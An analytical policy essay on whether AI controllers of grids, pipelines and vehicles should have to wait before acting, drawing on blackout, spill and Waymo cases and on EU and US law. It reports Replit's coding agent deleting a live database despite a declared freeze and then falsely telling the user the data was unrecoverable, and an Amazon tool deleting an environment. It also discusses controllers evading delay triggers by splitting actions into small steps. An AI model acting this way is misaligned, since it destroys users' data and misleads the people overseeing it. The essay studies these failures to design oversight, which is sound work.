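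Later research by the analyst firm Forrester reached a similar but more qualified conclusion. *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly correlated with system availability, but sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability or with the share of changes that failed. This evidence is also correlational, but it suggests that boards help little when they must review every change.

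The evidence from British finance is similar. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, examined how firms managed changes during 2019. Boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes reviewed, and some had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports the regulator's suggestion that boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. It is useful to keep two teams from altering the same system on the same night, and Rogers would have benefited from more of that coordination.

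A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, because engineers may fix weak proposals before submitting them. But 3.8 per cent of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes, according to Out-Law News. The rate for emergency changes was slightly lower, at 1.5 per cent, even though firms normally shorten the process for them. The regulator thought staff might be more alert to risk in an emergency. Emergency changes may also be simpler on average, so the figures do not show that skipping review is safe.

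Boards, like control rooms, have limited attention. A board with four hours a week to consider 120 changes can spend two minutes on each, or 40 minutes on each if it sees only the six riskiest.

### AI agents and change freezes

AI agents now change computer systems as well as advise on them, and a freeze does not stop an agent that still has access to make changes. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered.

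Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. The agent wrote that it had deleted the data because it panicked, but such text is weak evidence of the cause. A clearer practical cause is that the freeze existed only as an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

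The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption of one of the company's cloud services the previous December. According to the report, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon instead blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended. It said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

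In March, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers in Amazon's retail business would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes after a series of outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under discussion had involved AI tools, and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

The two explanations of the December failure are compatible, because a tool can choose a destructive step and loose permissions can let that step take effect. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage whichever was the main cause. An operator could enforce a freeze by withdrawing the agent's credentials for making changes until the freeze ends. A log of refused attempts would then show whether the agent tried to make changes during the freeze.

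### When the AI controller itself changes

Updating an AI controller's model falls under both change-window rules and deliberation-delay rules. Installing the update is a planned change. The old version's actions don't count as precedent for the new one, so after an update on Monday night, everything the controller does on Tuesday is unprecedented and would be subject to a deliberation delay.

Engineers can avoid discarding the old version's record after an update by replaying its past decisions. Suppose they give the new version 10,000 recorded situations, and it issues the same command as the old version in 9,700. The old record remains good evidence for those commands, because a pump responds the same way whichever program starts it. Reviewers study the other 300 cases before the change window. Once the new version is running, actions like those 300 wait for review until it has built up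 its own record.

Replay tests single decisions better than sequences. If the new version keeps a pump off when the old one started it, the logged reservoir levels no longer show what would happen next, so engineers need a simulator for the following hours. They can also run the new version in shadow mode, where it computes commands alongside the old one but doesn't carry them out. This too shows only what the new version would do in conditions the old one created.

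When the window opens, an action that the old version of the controller proposed may still be waiting for approval. The simplest rule is to cancel it and let the new version propose its own. Otherwise, the network could carry out a plan that the new version would not have chosen.

Rolling back an update restores the old program but not the earlier state of the network. If the new version has drained two reservoirs by 6 a.m., the old one may have to operate at water levels it has never handled, where some of its routine commands are untested. A rollback plan for an AI controller therefore needs physical safeguards, such as a minimum reservoir level during the trial or an operator ready to refill the reservoirs by hand.

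A controller that learns while running has no obvious point for a review. Suppose it updates itself every hour, and each update changes its command in one situation in a thousand. Each update looks negligible, but CIP-010 allows 35 days between checks for unauthorised changes, which is enough time for 840 updates. If the changes are spread randomly across situations, the controller will have changed its command at least once in about 57 per cent of them by the end of that period.

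The safest arrangement is to keep the version in charge fixed while a copy learns from the data, then release the copy through the normal change process. This slows adaptation, for instance when a new solar farm alters the afternoon flows. As a compromise, the version in charge can automatically adjust a few quantities, such as a correction to the day's demand forecast, within a tested range. As with actions split into small steps, the operator should measure drift from the last version people reviewed.

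Some live commands also alter the control system. A controller might lower the reservoir level at which an alarm sounds, or turn off an automatic pump start. These changes last until somebody reverses them, whereas opening a valve for an hour mainly affects that hour. Such changes should therefore go through the change process even when the controller makes them during normal operation. If one is urgent, it can take effect temporarily and expire unless an engineer makes it permanent. During a freeze, the operator would withdraw the controller's permission to alter alarms, limits and its own settings, but still let it run the pumps.

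## Emergencies in which waiting does harm

A failing grid or a burst pipeline usually leaves much less time to act than a software update does. In the emergencies described here, no law imposed a deliberation delay on an AI controller. People lost time by switching equipment by hand, misreading alarms or waiting in a queue. The cases still show how much time a mandatory delay would have had to fit into. In two of them, equipment also acted too soon.

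### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected about 50 million people, and Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about four the next morning. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

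Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Operators can counter the rise by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

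In the half hour before the Spanish blackout of 28 April 2025, voltage and power on the grid twice began to swing. Voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid at times dropped to 375 kilovolts, so the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (REE), disconnected some of its reactors, which lower voltage. Operators also followed an agreed procedure, reconnecting spare lines and cutting exports to France. This stopped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. REE's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) records that staff began reconnecting reactors at 12:22. Ten minutes later, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service and the voltage looked normal.

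| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Large solar and wind plants begin to reduce output, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing another 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, removing 928 megawatts within about a second |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
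| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage and helped to disconnect the next plant. Just 22 seconds after the Granada failure, the grids of Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronization with the rest of the European grid.

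The remaining reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but Spanish operators connect them by hand. An operator has to notice the voltage rising, choose a reactor and send the command. If connecting each reactor took 30 seconds (an invented figure), an operator who reacted instantly at 12:32:00 could have connected only two before 12:33:19. Operators also had reason to be careful, because the voltage had been too low a few minutes earlier.

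In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly, according to Bialek. The expert panel recommends automatic control for other grids. Engineers would then deliberate in advance, when they choose the voltage at which a reactor connects.

A deliberation delay would have been useless at this speed. If an AI controller had proposed connecting the reactors at 12:32:00 and then waited five minutes, the grid would have collapsed more than three and a half minutes before the wait ended. A novelty detector might well have triggered that wait because, although connecting a reactor is routine, nobody had seen a European grid in this condition before. The delay would have been harmful even though the detector was right that the condition was new.

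### Plants that disconnected too soon

Some automatic equipment in Spain acted too quickly. REE reports that plants connected to the 400-kilovolt grid must withstand 440 kilovolts for at least an hour without disconnecting. This compulsory wait gives operators time to bring the voltage down. The expert panel found that many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants disconnected with no time delay to let a brief voltage spike pass.

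*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the Granada transformer disconnected while the voltage on its grid side was 417.9 kilovolts, well within the Spanish limit of 435. REE infers that the voltage was too high only on the plants' side, because the transformer's tap changer, which adjusts the voltage ratio between the two sides, had not kept up. Bialek explains that tap changers have built-in delays to avoid needless wear. If REE is right, a delay that is sensible in normal operation helped start the cascade.

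REE has an interest in blaming the plants. In April 2026, Spain's markets regulator opened proceedings against both REE and the large power companies. The expert panel's findings support part of REE's account. But the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the third group disconnected, so nobody can say with confidence that correct settings would have saved the grid.

The reactors should have been connected immediately, because that would have lowered the voltage, while the plants should have stayed connected for as long as they safely could, because disconnecting them raised it. A rule that set the same delay for every action in an unfamiliar condition would have been wrong for one of these two actions.

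Load shedding also started automatically because the loss of so many plants had lowered the frequency. It worked as designed but raised the voltage further, since the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power too. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. Engineers had designed these defences for a shortage of generation, so their advance deliberation did not cover this emergency.

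### Decisions that operators could have made earlier

Operators had much of their useful thinking time before 12:32. A power station in Andalusia that normally helped control voltage had become unavailable the evening before. According to Gouverneur, REE used another plant overnight, then studied the grid in the morning and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. After the swings, REE did call up a gas plant, which needed an hour and a half to start. To have that plant running at 12:32, operators would have had to call it by about 11:02, an hour before the first large swing.

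Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, more reserve equipment for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It would therefore have been better to get a second opinion during the morning study than in the last minute. A half-hour review that morning would have done almost no harm, though the reviewer might have agreed that no replacement was necessary.

Other remedies had been pending for years. Morão's *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (2026) estimates that Spain had 24 gigawatts of renewable plant capable of controlling voltage. But REE emailed reactive power instructions to these plants, which had several days to comply. In Portugal, similar plants receive such instructions automatically and respond in real time. REE had asked for new rules and was waiting for approval. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) suggests that this wait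 may show the danger of slow governance.

### The load that nobody shed in 2003

Operators in Ohio had much longer to act on 14 August 2003, before a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm system failed in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy. From 15:05, several of the utility's main lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected.

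By about 15:46, FirstEnergy and its neighbours had begun to realise that the grid was in danger. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* concludes that the only remedy that might still have worked was to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. An earlier version of the report put the figure at 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts and rising rapidly. Nobody disconnected any of this demand. At 16:06, FirstEnergy lost another major line and the failures spread out of control.

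The Task Force adds that 15:46 may already have been too late. Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, was more confident that shedding 1,500 megawatts would have worked. She told reporters that the failure would then have been "a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Both views could be right if she meant shedding the load earlier in the afternoon.

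Disconnecting 1,500 megawatts would have been serious, but much smaller than the blackout. It was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand, which was about 12,080 megawatts at 15:00, while the blackout cut off about 61,800 megawatts. If an operator had seen a 10 per cent chance of a blackout that large, and a 50 per cent chance that shedding load would prevent it, shedding load would have reduced the expected loss by 0.1 × 0.5 × 61,800, or about 3,100 megawatts. That is about twice the amount shed, assuming that both outages would have lasted equally long.

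The Task Force found that the grid was still operating reliably just before 15:05. A ten-minute review soon afterwards would probably have done little harm, but the same delay at 15:46 might have taken away the last chance to prevent the blackout.

A human reviewer might also have made the wrong decision. A dispatcher who does not know that the alarms have failed will probably take a quiet screen to mean that the grid is operating normally. If an AI controller had proposed cutting power to part of Cleveland, that dispatcher would have had good reason to refuse, and the refusal would have blocked the proposal whether the rule required confirmation or only allowed cancellation. More time would have helped only if the dispatcher had used it to phone neighbouring utilities or check measurements from another source.

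The AI controller might have missed the danger too. The regional coordinator, MISO, had a program that estimated the state of the grid, but it gave no reliable results for most of the afternoon, partly because its model showed a disconnected line as still in service. An analyst had also turned off the program's automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to turn them back on before going to lunch. A controller that relied on the same model would also have treated the disconnected line as in service.

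FirstEnergy's predecessor shed load in Cleveland in June 1994 to avoid a voltage collapse, which showed that the action could work there. A detector that checked grid conditions might still have flagged it in 2003, because different lines were out of service. Whether load shedding is safe also depends on the voltage. Cutting demand supports the voltage when it is sagging, as it was in Ohio, but made matters worse in Spain, where the voltage was too high.

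Operators in 2003 already had a 30-minute deadline for returning the grid to a reliable state, much like the one in NERC's former requirement R4. FirstEnergy's staff could not meet it because they did not know the 30 minutes had begun.

### The ten-minute rule at Marshall

The pipeline company Enbridge had a shorter deadline and clear alarms, but its staff kept running a burst oil pipeline. The line ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010. NTSB's *Marshall, Michigan* (2012), a summary by the US accident investigator, states that nobody discovered or dealt with the rupture for more than 17 hours. During that time, Enbridge started the line twice, which released 81 per cent of the 843,444 gallons spilled.

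Enbridge's rule for this situation required controllers to shut the line down if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. The company adopted the rule in response to a spill in Minnesota in March 1991. Staff had blamed the alarms on faulty instruments and column separation, a gap that forms when part of the oil in a pipe turns to vapour, and kept pumping into the broken line for more than an hour.

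Staff made the same mistake in 2010. The US pipeline regulator's notice of violation (PHMSA, 2012) describes the first restart, which began at about 4 a.m. Within minutes, alarms showed that pressure at Marshall had not risen as expected and that much more oil was entering the line than leaving it. The controller, supervisors and support staff discussed the problem for about an hour while the pumps kept running.

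Column separation was a tempting explanation because it produces some of the same readings as a rupture. When a controller restarts a line with a gap in it, the first oil fills the gap, so less comes out at the far end and pressure rises slowly. Unlike a rupture, a gap eventually fills, so a ten-minute limit is reasonable only if the gap should have filled by then. Engineers therefore need to calculate the limit for each line.

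Knowing the history did not ensure that people followed the rule. The Tyee (2012), a Canadian news site, reports that the regional manager on duty knew why the company had adopted it. He still approved a third restart, though only two took place.

The staff at Marshall deliberated while the pumps were running. A stopped oil pipeline is usually a good safe hold, since the main harm is late delivery. If they had left the line off after the rupture, the spill might have been about 160,000 gallons, a fifth of its actual size. They could then have taken hours to study the alarms and send somebody to look at the pipe.

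A deliberation delay would have been valuable at Marshall if it had applied to restarting the pipeline, whereas stopping it needed a time limit. Approach locking on railways makes the same distinction, since it lets a signal turn red at once while the points stay locked.

### Legal maximums and legal minimums

In 2022, PHMSA set a time limit for isolating ruptures on many new and replaced pipelines at least six inches in diameter. Operators must close the valves that isolate the broken section as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 minutes after identifying the rupture.

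The clock starts when the operator identifies the rupture, so the rule depends heavily on how quickly staff do that. If a similar limit at Marshall had started only when staff accepted that the pipe had burst, they could have met it more than 17 hours after the oil began to escape. Enbridge's ten-minute rule was stricter in this respect, because unexplained readings were enough to start the clock. A deadline for an AI controller should also start from something equipment can measure, such as a pressure drop of a set size.

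A legal maximum on the time before acting makes sense when the danger grows with time and the protective action has known, limited consequences, while a legal minimum makes sense when the system can stay as it is and the proposed action might do great harm. Both can apply to the same action if the minimum leaves enough time to finish before the maximum. If an operator has 30 minutes to isolate a section and the valves take four minutes to close, a ten-minute deliberation delay leaves enough time but a 30-minute delay does not.

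Even a delay that fits within the time available may be a bad idea. If an oil pipeline burst, oil would escape throughout a ten-minute delay, and a reviewer could add little if several instruments already showed the break. A quick automated check would still be worthwhile, because closing a valve against fast-moving oil can cause a pressure surge that damages the pipe elsewhere. The controller should stop the pumps first and then close the valves in a safe order.

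Maximum times also cause unnecessary shutdowns. In a hypothetical example, one in 50 unexplained alarms indicates a real rupture, a shutdown costs $200,000, and another hour of pumping into a broken pipe does $50 million of damage. Shutting down every time prevents an average of $1 million in damage per alarm, five times the cost of the shutdown. A gas line that heats a town in January is a harder case, since shutting it down could leave homes without heat for days.

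### Waymo cars in the San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that choice first. This confirmation step was a small deliberation delay in everyday use.

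Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also acknowledges that a sudden spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the slow replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites figures that Waymo disclosed to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, about two per car. After 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on without anyone having to retrieve it.

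That leaves as many as 64 stops in which somebody may have had to move the car. The figures also do not show how long the other stops lasted, and Waymo has asked the regulator to keep the detailed data confidential. It is also unclear how many of the stops were due to requests for confirmation rather than to other possible causes, such as a traffic jam or another stranded car.

Some stops had serious effects. The city sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m. It met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A third delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

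Emergency dispatchers then called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. While they waited, the dispatchers could not tell Waymo which cars to move first.

### How a queue of confirmations grows

A confirmation that takes seconds on an ordinary day can take much longer when every car needs one. Suppose a fleet of several thousand cars sends 90 requests a minute, and remote staff can answer 60. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after half an hour 900 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

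| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Few | Usually under a minute |
| 75 | 450 | 7.5 minutes |
| 90 | 900 | 15 minutes |
| 120 | 1,800 | 30 minutes |

The wait hardly changes until requests exceed what staff can handle, and then it grows for as long as the overload lasts. A company that normally gets five requests a minute and has staff who can answer 60 may cope well with small outages and so overestimate how large an outage it can handle. Waymo reports that its approach had worked in smaller outages.

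The backlog also continues after the power returns. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, staff can reduce the queue by 40 a minute, so a queue of 900 cars takes more than 22 minutes to clear. San Francisco received the most reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service at 5:55.

Hiring more staff would help, but a company would have to pay for people who had little to do on most days. Answering the most urgent requests first would have helped the ambulance, but somebody has to know which requests are urgent. A third remedy is to answer many cars at once. Their requests were all about the same outage, so a supervisor could have confirmed it on a map and told every car in the area to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Individual cars would then have needed help only with unusual junctions.

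Waymo chose a similar approach. It is giving its cars more information about power outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company says it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. In the example, reducing the cars' requests by a third would be enough to stop the queue from growing.

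The change is sensible, but the 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence for it than they look. Some of those cars crossed only after a person had confirmed the choice, so the total does not show how they would have behaved alone. Waymo could learn more from its log of confirmation requests. If staff agreed with the car in 998 of 1,000 cases, for example, the confirmations added little safety, unless the car had been about to pull out in front of a bus in one of the other two.

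### The freeway closure of November 2026

Less than a year later, Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake. Fortune reported in November 2026 that several of them had entered a section of freeway closed for construction. One tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says the incident caused no collisions or injuries.

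The December update concerned dark signals on city streets, so it may have had nothing to do with this error. But the two events show that a company cannot simply make its cars more cautious or more decisive in general, because a car that hesitates at a dark junction can block an ambulance, and one that keeps going at a closed road can hit a worker.

Waiting would have done little harm for the car that met the patrol, because traffic had already stopped and the car could have stayed behind the police vehicles for as long as necessary. But a car approaching a closure at 65 miles an hour covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, and stopping in a moving lane to wait for an answer could cause a crash. It has to slow down early, or get news of the closure from the road authority or from the first Waymo car to reach it.

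An obvious physical sign can also let a driverless car decide what to do without asking a person. Police cars across a lane mean that a driver should not pass, whatever the car's map shows. A simple rule against passing them without a signal from an officer or approval from remote staff would delay very few trips, because a police roadblock is unlikely to stop hundreds of cars at once, as dark traffic lights can in a citywide outage.

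### What separates the cases

Whether waiting was likely to help or harm depended on how much time was available, whether a safe hold existed, and whether many decisions needed attention at once.

| Case | Time available | Safe hold | Many decisions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting reactors in Spain | About a minute | No | Yes |
| Shedding load in Ohio | Perhaps 40 minutes at first, and little or none by 15:46 | No | No |
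| Stopping the pipeline at Marshall | Minutes, with oil escaping throughout | No, while the pumps ran | No |
| Restarting the pipeline | Hours | Yes, with the pumps off | No |
| Crossing dark junctions | Minutes, or none with an ambulance behind | Only out of the traffic lane | Yes |
| Passing the police roadblock | As long as the closure lasted | Yes, behind the patrol cars | No |

The table omits novelty because it does not separate well the cases that needed immediate action from those that needed a delay. The reactors in Spain should have been connected immediately even though nobody had seen the grid in that condition, while the restart at Marshall should have waited despite readings that closely resembled those of 1991. Novelty indicates how likely a mistake is, but not whether there is time to look for one.

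Whether a hold is safe also depends on who else it affects. A Waymo car that stops at a junction keeps its passenger safe but endangers a patient in the ambulance behind it, and hundreds of stopped cars can block a district. Similarly, when the British flight-planning system shut itself down in 2023, it protected its data but stranded passengers. Engineers therefore need to test a hold on all controllers at once, as well as on each one separately.

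These cases are a biased sample of what delays do. Investigators write reports about blackouts and spills, but not about the times a dispatcher takes ten minutes, spots a mistake and cancels the action. The cases can show where a delay would have been dangerous, but not how often delays do more harm than good. They are still a strong argument for an emergency exemption in any law that requires waiting.

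Before it starts to wait, a controller can estimate the time available from its forecast and confirm that the hold is still safe. A single controller has no way to measure the third condition, the length of the queue, so the review desk should send every controller its current waiting time. If the desk is 15 minutes behind and an overloaded line has eight minutes left, the controller should use a fallback that engineers have already tested, such as moving a small amount of demand to another line, instead of joining the queue. It should also tell the operator that nobody has reviewed the larger plan.

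## Writing the rule into law

No law appears to set a minimum time that an AI controller must wait before acting. Existing rules require that people can intervene or that operators have a plan, and the most detailed rules do not apply yet. US rules require some conventional equipment to wait, as with approach locking on railways, but these waits are not for deliberation.

### What the law requires now

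The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and aviation mostly come under their own laws, and the EU plans to add similar requirements to those laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk duties for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Operators must already support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the amended text requires no particular level.

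From December 2027, the European Commission's *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26(5), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires an operator to suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a risk. Neither provision sets a minimum time between decision and action, and the two-person rule in Article 14(5) covers only biometric identification. If a controller opened five switches in one second, nobody would have time to press the stop button, even if it worked. Because the Act requires effective human oversight, a regulator could argue that people need enough time to intervene, but it would have to decide how much.

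Some AI controllers may not count as safety components. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation does not qualify. If a European utility bought a dispatch agent like the one in Xinchang, the supplier might describe it as a tool for using more solar power. The agent should still qualify if a wrong switching plan could cut power to a hospital.

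The boundary between high-risk and other AI is hard to apply. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Critical Infrastructure*, classify AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, along with AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. They exclude a tool that predicts outages and warns the control room, even though operators may switch loads because of its warning. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the draft, AI is high-risk only if its user is also an organisation officially designated as a "critical entity". The same program could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another.

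Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Suppliers may also keep selling an unchanged model, which gives them a reason to put products on the market early. It is unclear whether retraining a controller would count as a significant change.

The most specific advice for control rooms is voluntary. In December 2025, the US cyber security agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. It warns that problems can escalate before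 operators notice them, and that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. It also says that where AI changes control logic, operators should add points at which a person can intervene. A deliberation delay would create such a point, but the guidance does not recommend a specific length.

The first draft of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to disable an AI system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", but legislators dropped the time requirement. It would have limited how long the handover could take, without setting a minimum wait before an action. Operators would also have had to test a fallback for running the facility without AI.

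MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator's remaining duty is to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the AI. This duty applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define.

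The act could also obstruct a waiting rule. The version the Montana Legislature passed allows restrictions on the lawful private use of computing only if they are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A state agency that ordered a ten-minute wait might have to meet that test. The draft named the ability to return infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the final text names only the risk policy. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still argue that preventing a blackout qualifies.

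Few laws address stopping AI, either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system.

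That share probably makes human stops of AI systems look rarer than they are, because a prompt stop may prevent the harm and leave no incident to record. A more useful finding for legislators is that, in most cases of physical harm where a stop was possible but absent, people lacked the technical means to stop the system, not the legal authority. A supervisor cannot use a legal right to cancel a valve command unless the control system can hold the command first.

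### Five premises for a mandate

The argument for making the wait compulsory depends on five claims:

1. AI controllers err less predictably in unfamiliar conditions.
2. A wait lets somebody catch the error.
3. The error costs more than the wait.
4. Operators left alone would wait too little.
5. A regulator can write a trigger that is hard to evade.

Voluntary guidance would be sufficient if operators already waited long enough on their own. If they could easily evade the condition that triggers the delay, the law would mainly burden the honest ones.

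An AI controller's mistakes are harder to predict in unfamiliar conditions because its behaviour depends on its training data. CISA warns that models can lose accuracy when their inputs differ from that data. But people also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, as the operators in Ohio did in 2003. A controller trained on 10,000 simulated storms may handle a storm better than any dispatcher.

This objection narrows the claim but does not refute it. A controller's record can be a poor guide to its next action even if the controller is no worse than a person. Copies of a controller also share its flaws. If 30 utilities use the same model, a flaw that appears only in extreme heat could cause 30 wrong actions in one afternoon, whereas 30 dispatchers would probably make different mistakes. The objection does support counting realistic simulator tests as precedent, which the definition of an unprecedented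 action already does.

A wait is less certain to let somebody catch the error. Reviewers tend to defer to machines, as Article 14 acknowledges. In the experiments described earlier, people accepted between a third and a half of the bad advice even under the better conditions. A sceptic could reasonably expect reviewers to sit through the ten minutes the law requires without really checking the decision.

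The law can reduce this problem by regulating how plans are reviewed as well as how long the delay lasts. It could require operators to test reviewers with flawed plans, as described earlier, and report the results. If reviewers stopped too few of those plans, the operator would have to restrict what the controller may do. An independent simulation can also run during the delay, and it does not depend on anyone's attention.

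A law has to cover both actions where an error would cost more than the delay and actions where the delay would cost more. In a hypothetical example, a regulator reviews 100 delayed actions. In 90 of them, the delay was worth an average of $400,000, or $36 million in total. In the other 10, it made an emergency worse at a cost of $5 million each, or $50 million in total. The mandate therefore caused a net loss of $14 million, even though the delay helped in 90% of cases.

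The mandate would have gained $26 million if an exemption had released eight of the ten emergencies, and $22.4 million if the exemption had also wrongly released nine of the other 90 actions. The case for a compulsory wait therefore depends heavily on how well the exemption works.

Operators may wait too little because they pay for the delay, while customers and neighbouring networks bear much of the cost of a mistake. Suppose a review prevents an average of $500,000 in damage, a tenth of which would fall on the operator, and each minute of delay costs the operator $10,000. The operator's own savings would justify a delay of up to five minutes, while the total savings would justify up to 50. Pendleton and colleagues compare the spread of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since.

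One objection to a legal mandate is that many operators are already cautious. PJM is not considering autonomous operation, and in Xiong'an a person must confirm every instruction. Utilities also fear the political consequences of a blackout, and those that earn a regulated return may gain little from acting faster. For now, the objection may be right about most operators.

But operators can become less cautious as the savings from AI grow. State Grid Zhejiang describes removing a pause in fault isolation as an improvement, and Waymo is reducing its confirmations. A careful operator can also suffer from a careless neighbour's mistake on the same grid. A regulator unsure whether a mandate is needed could first require operators to log how long each unprecedented action is delayed, then set a minimum delay if the logged delays are short or shrinking.

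The claim about the trigger is the weakest of the five. A controller can split an action into steps too small to trigger the delay, and an operator can define novelty so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. Existing rules leave similar choices to companies. CIP-010 lets each utility define which changes affect its security controls, and the EU's definition of a safety function depends on the purpose the provider states.

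A regulator could base the trigger for a delay on physical effects, such as the megawatts moved or the number of customers at risk, and take the figures from meters that the controller cannot alter. Inspectors could also submit test cases to check whether the system delays them. This approach should work well for large or irreversible actions. It would work less well for an unusual combination of small, familiar actions, because the regulator would have to rely on the operator's own novelty detector.

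### Alternatives to a compulsory wait

Tom Alrich, who writes about power grid cybersecurity, would bar AI from making operational decisions. In Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure*, he proposes four rules. The AI may only advise. There may be no time limit after which the AI decides for the human. The AI may not object if the human makes no decision. Company policy may not require the human to accept the AI's recommendation. Relays and similar devices would continue to make millisecond decisions.

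Alrich's proposal is easier to enforce than a deliberation delay because nobody has to determine which actions are unprecedented. It also prevents an untested plan from taking effect just because the reviewer was busy. But a law can remove only the legal time limit, and an overloaded line will still disconnect after 20 minutes, whether or not the dispatcher has decided. Alrich's rules would also prohibit agents like the one in Xinchang from carrying out thousands of routine actions that they may handle well.

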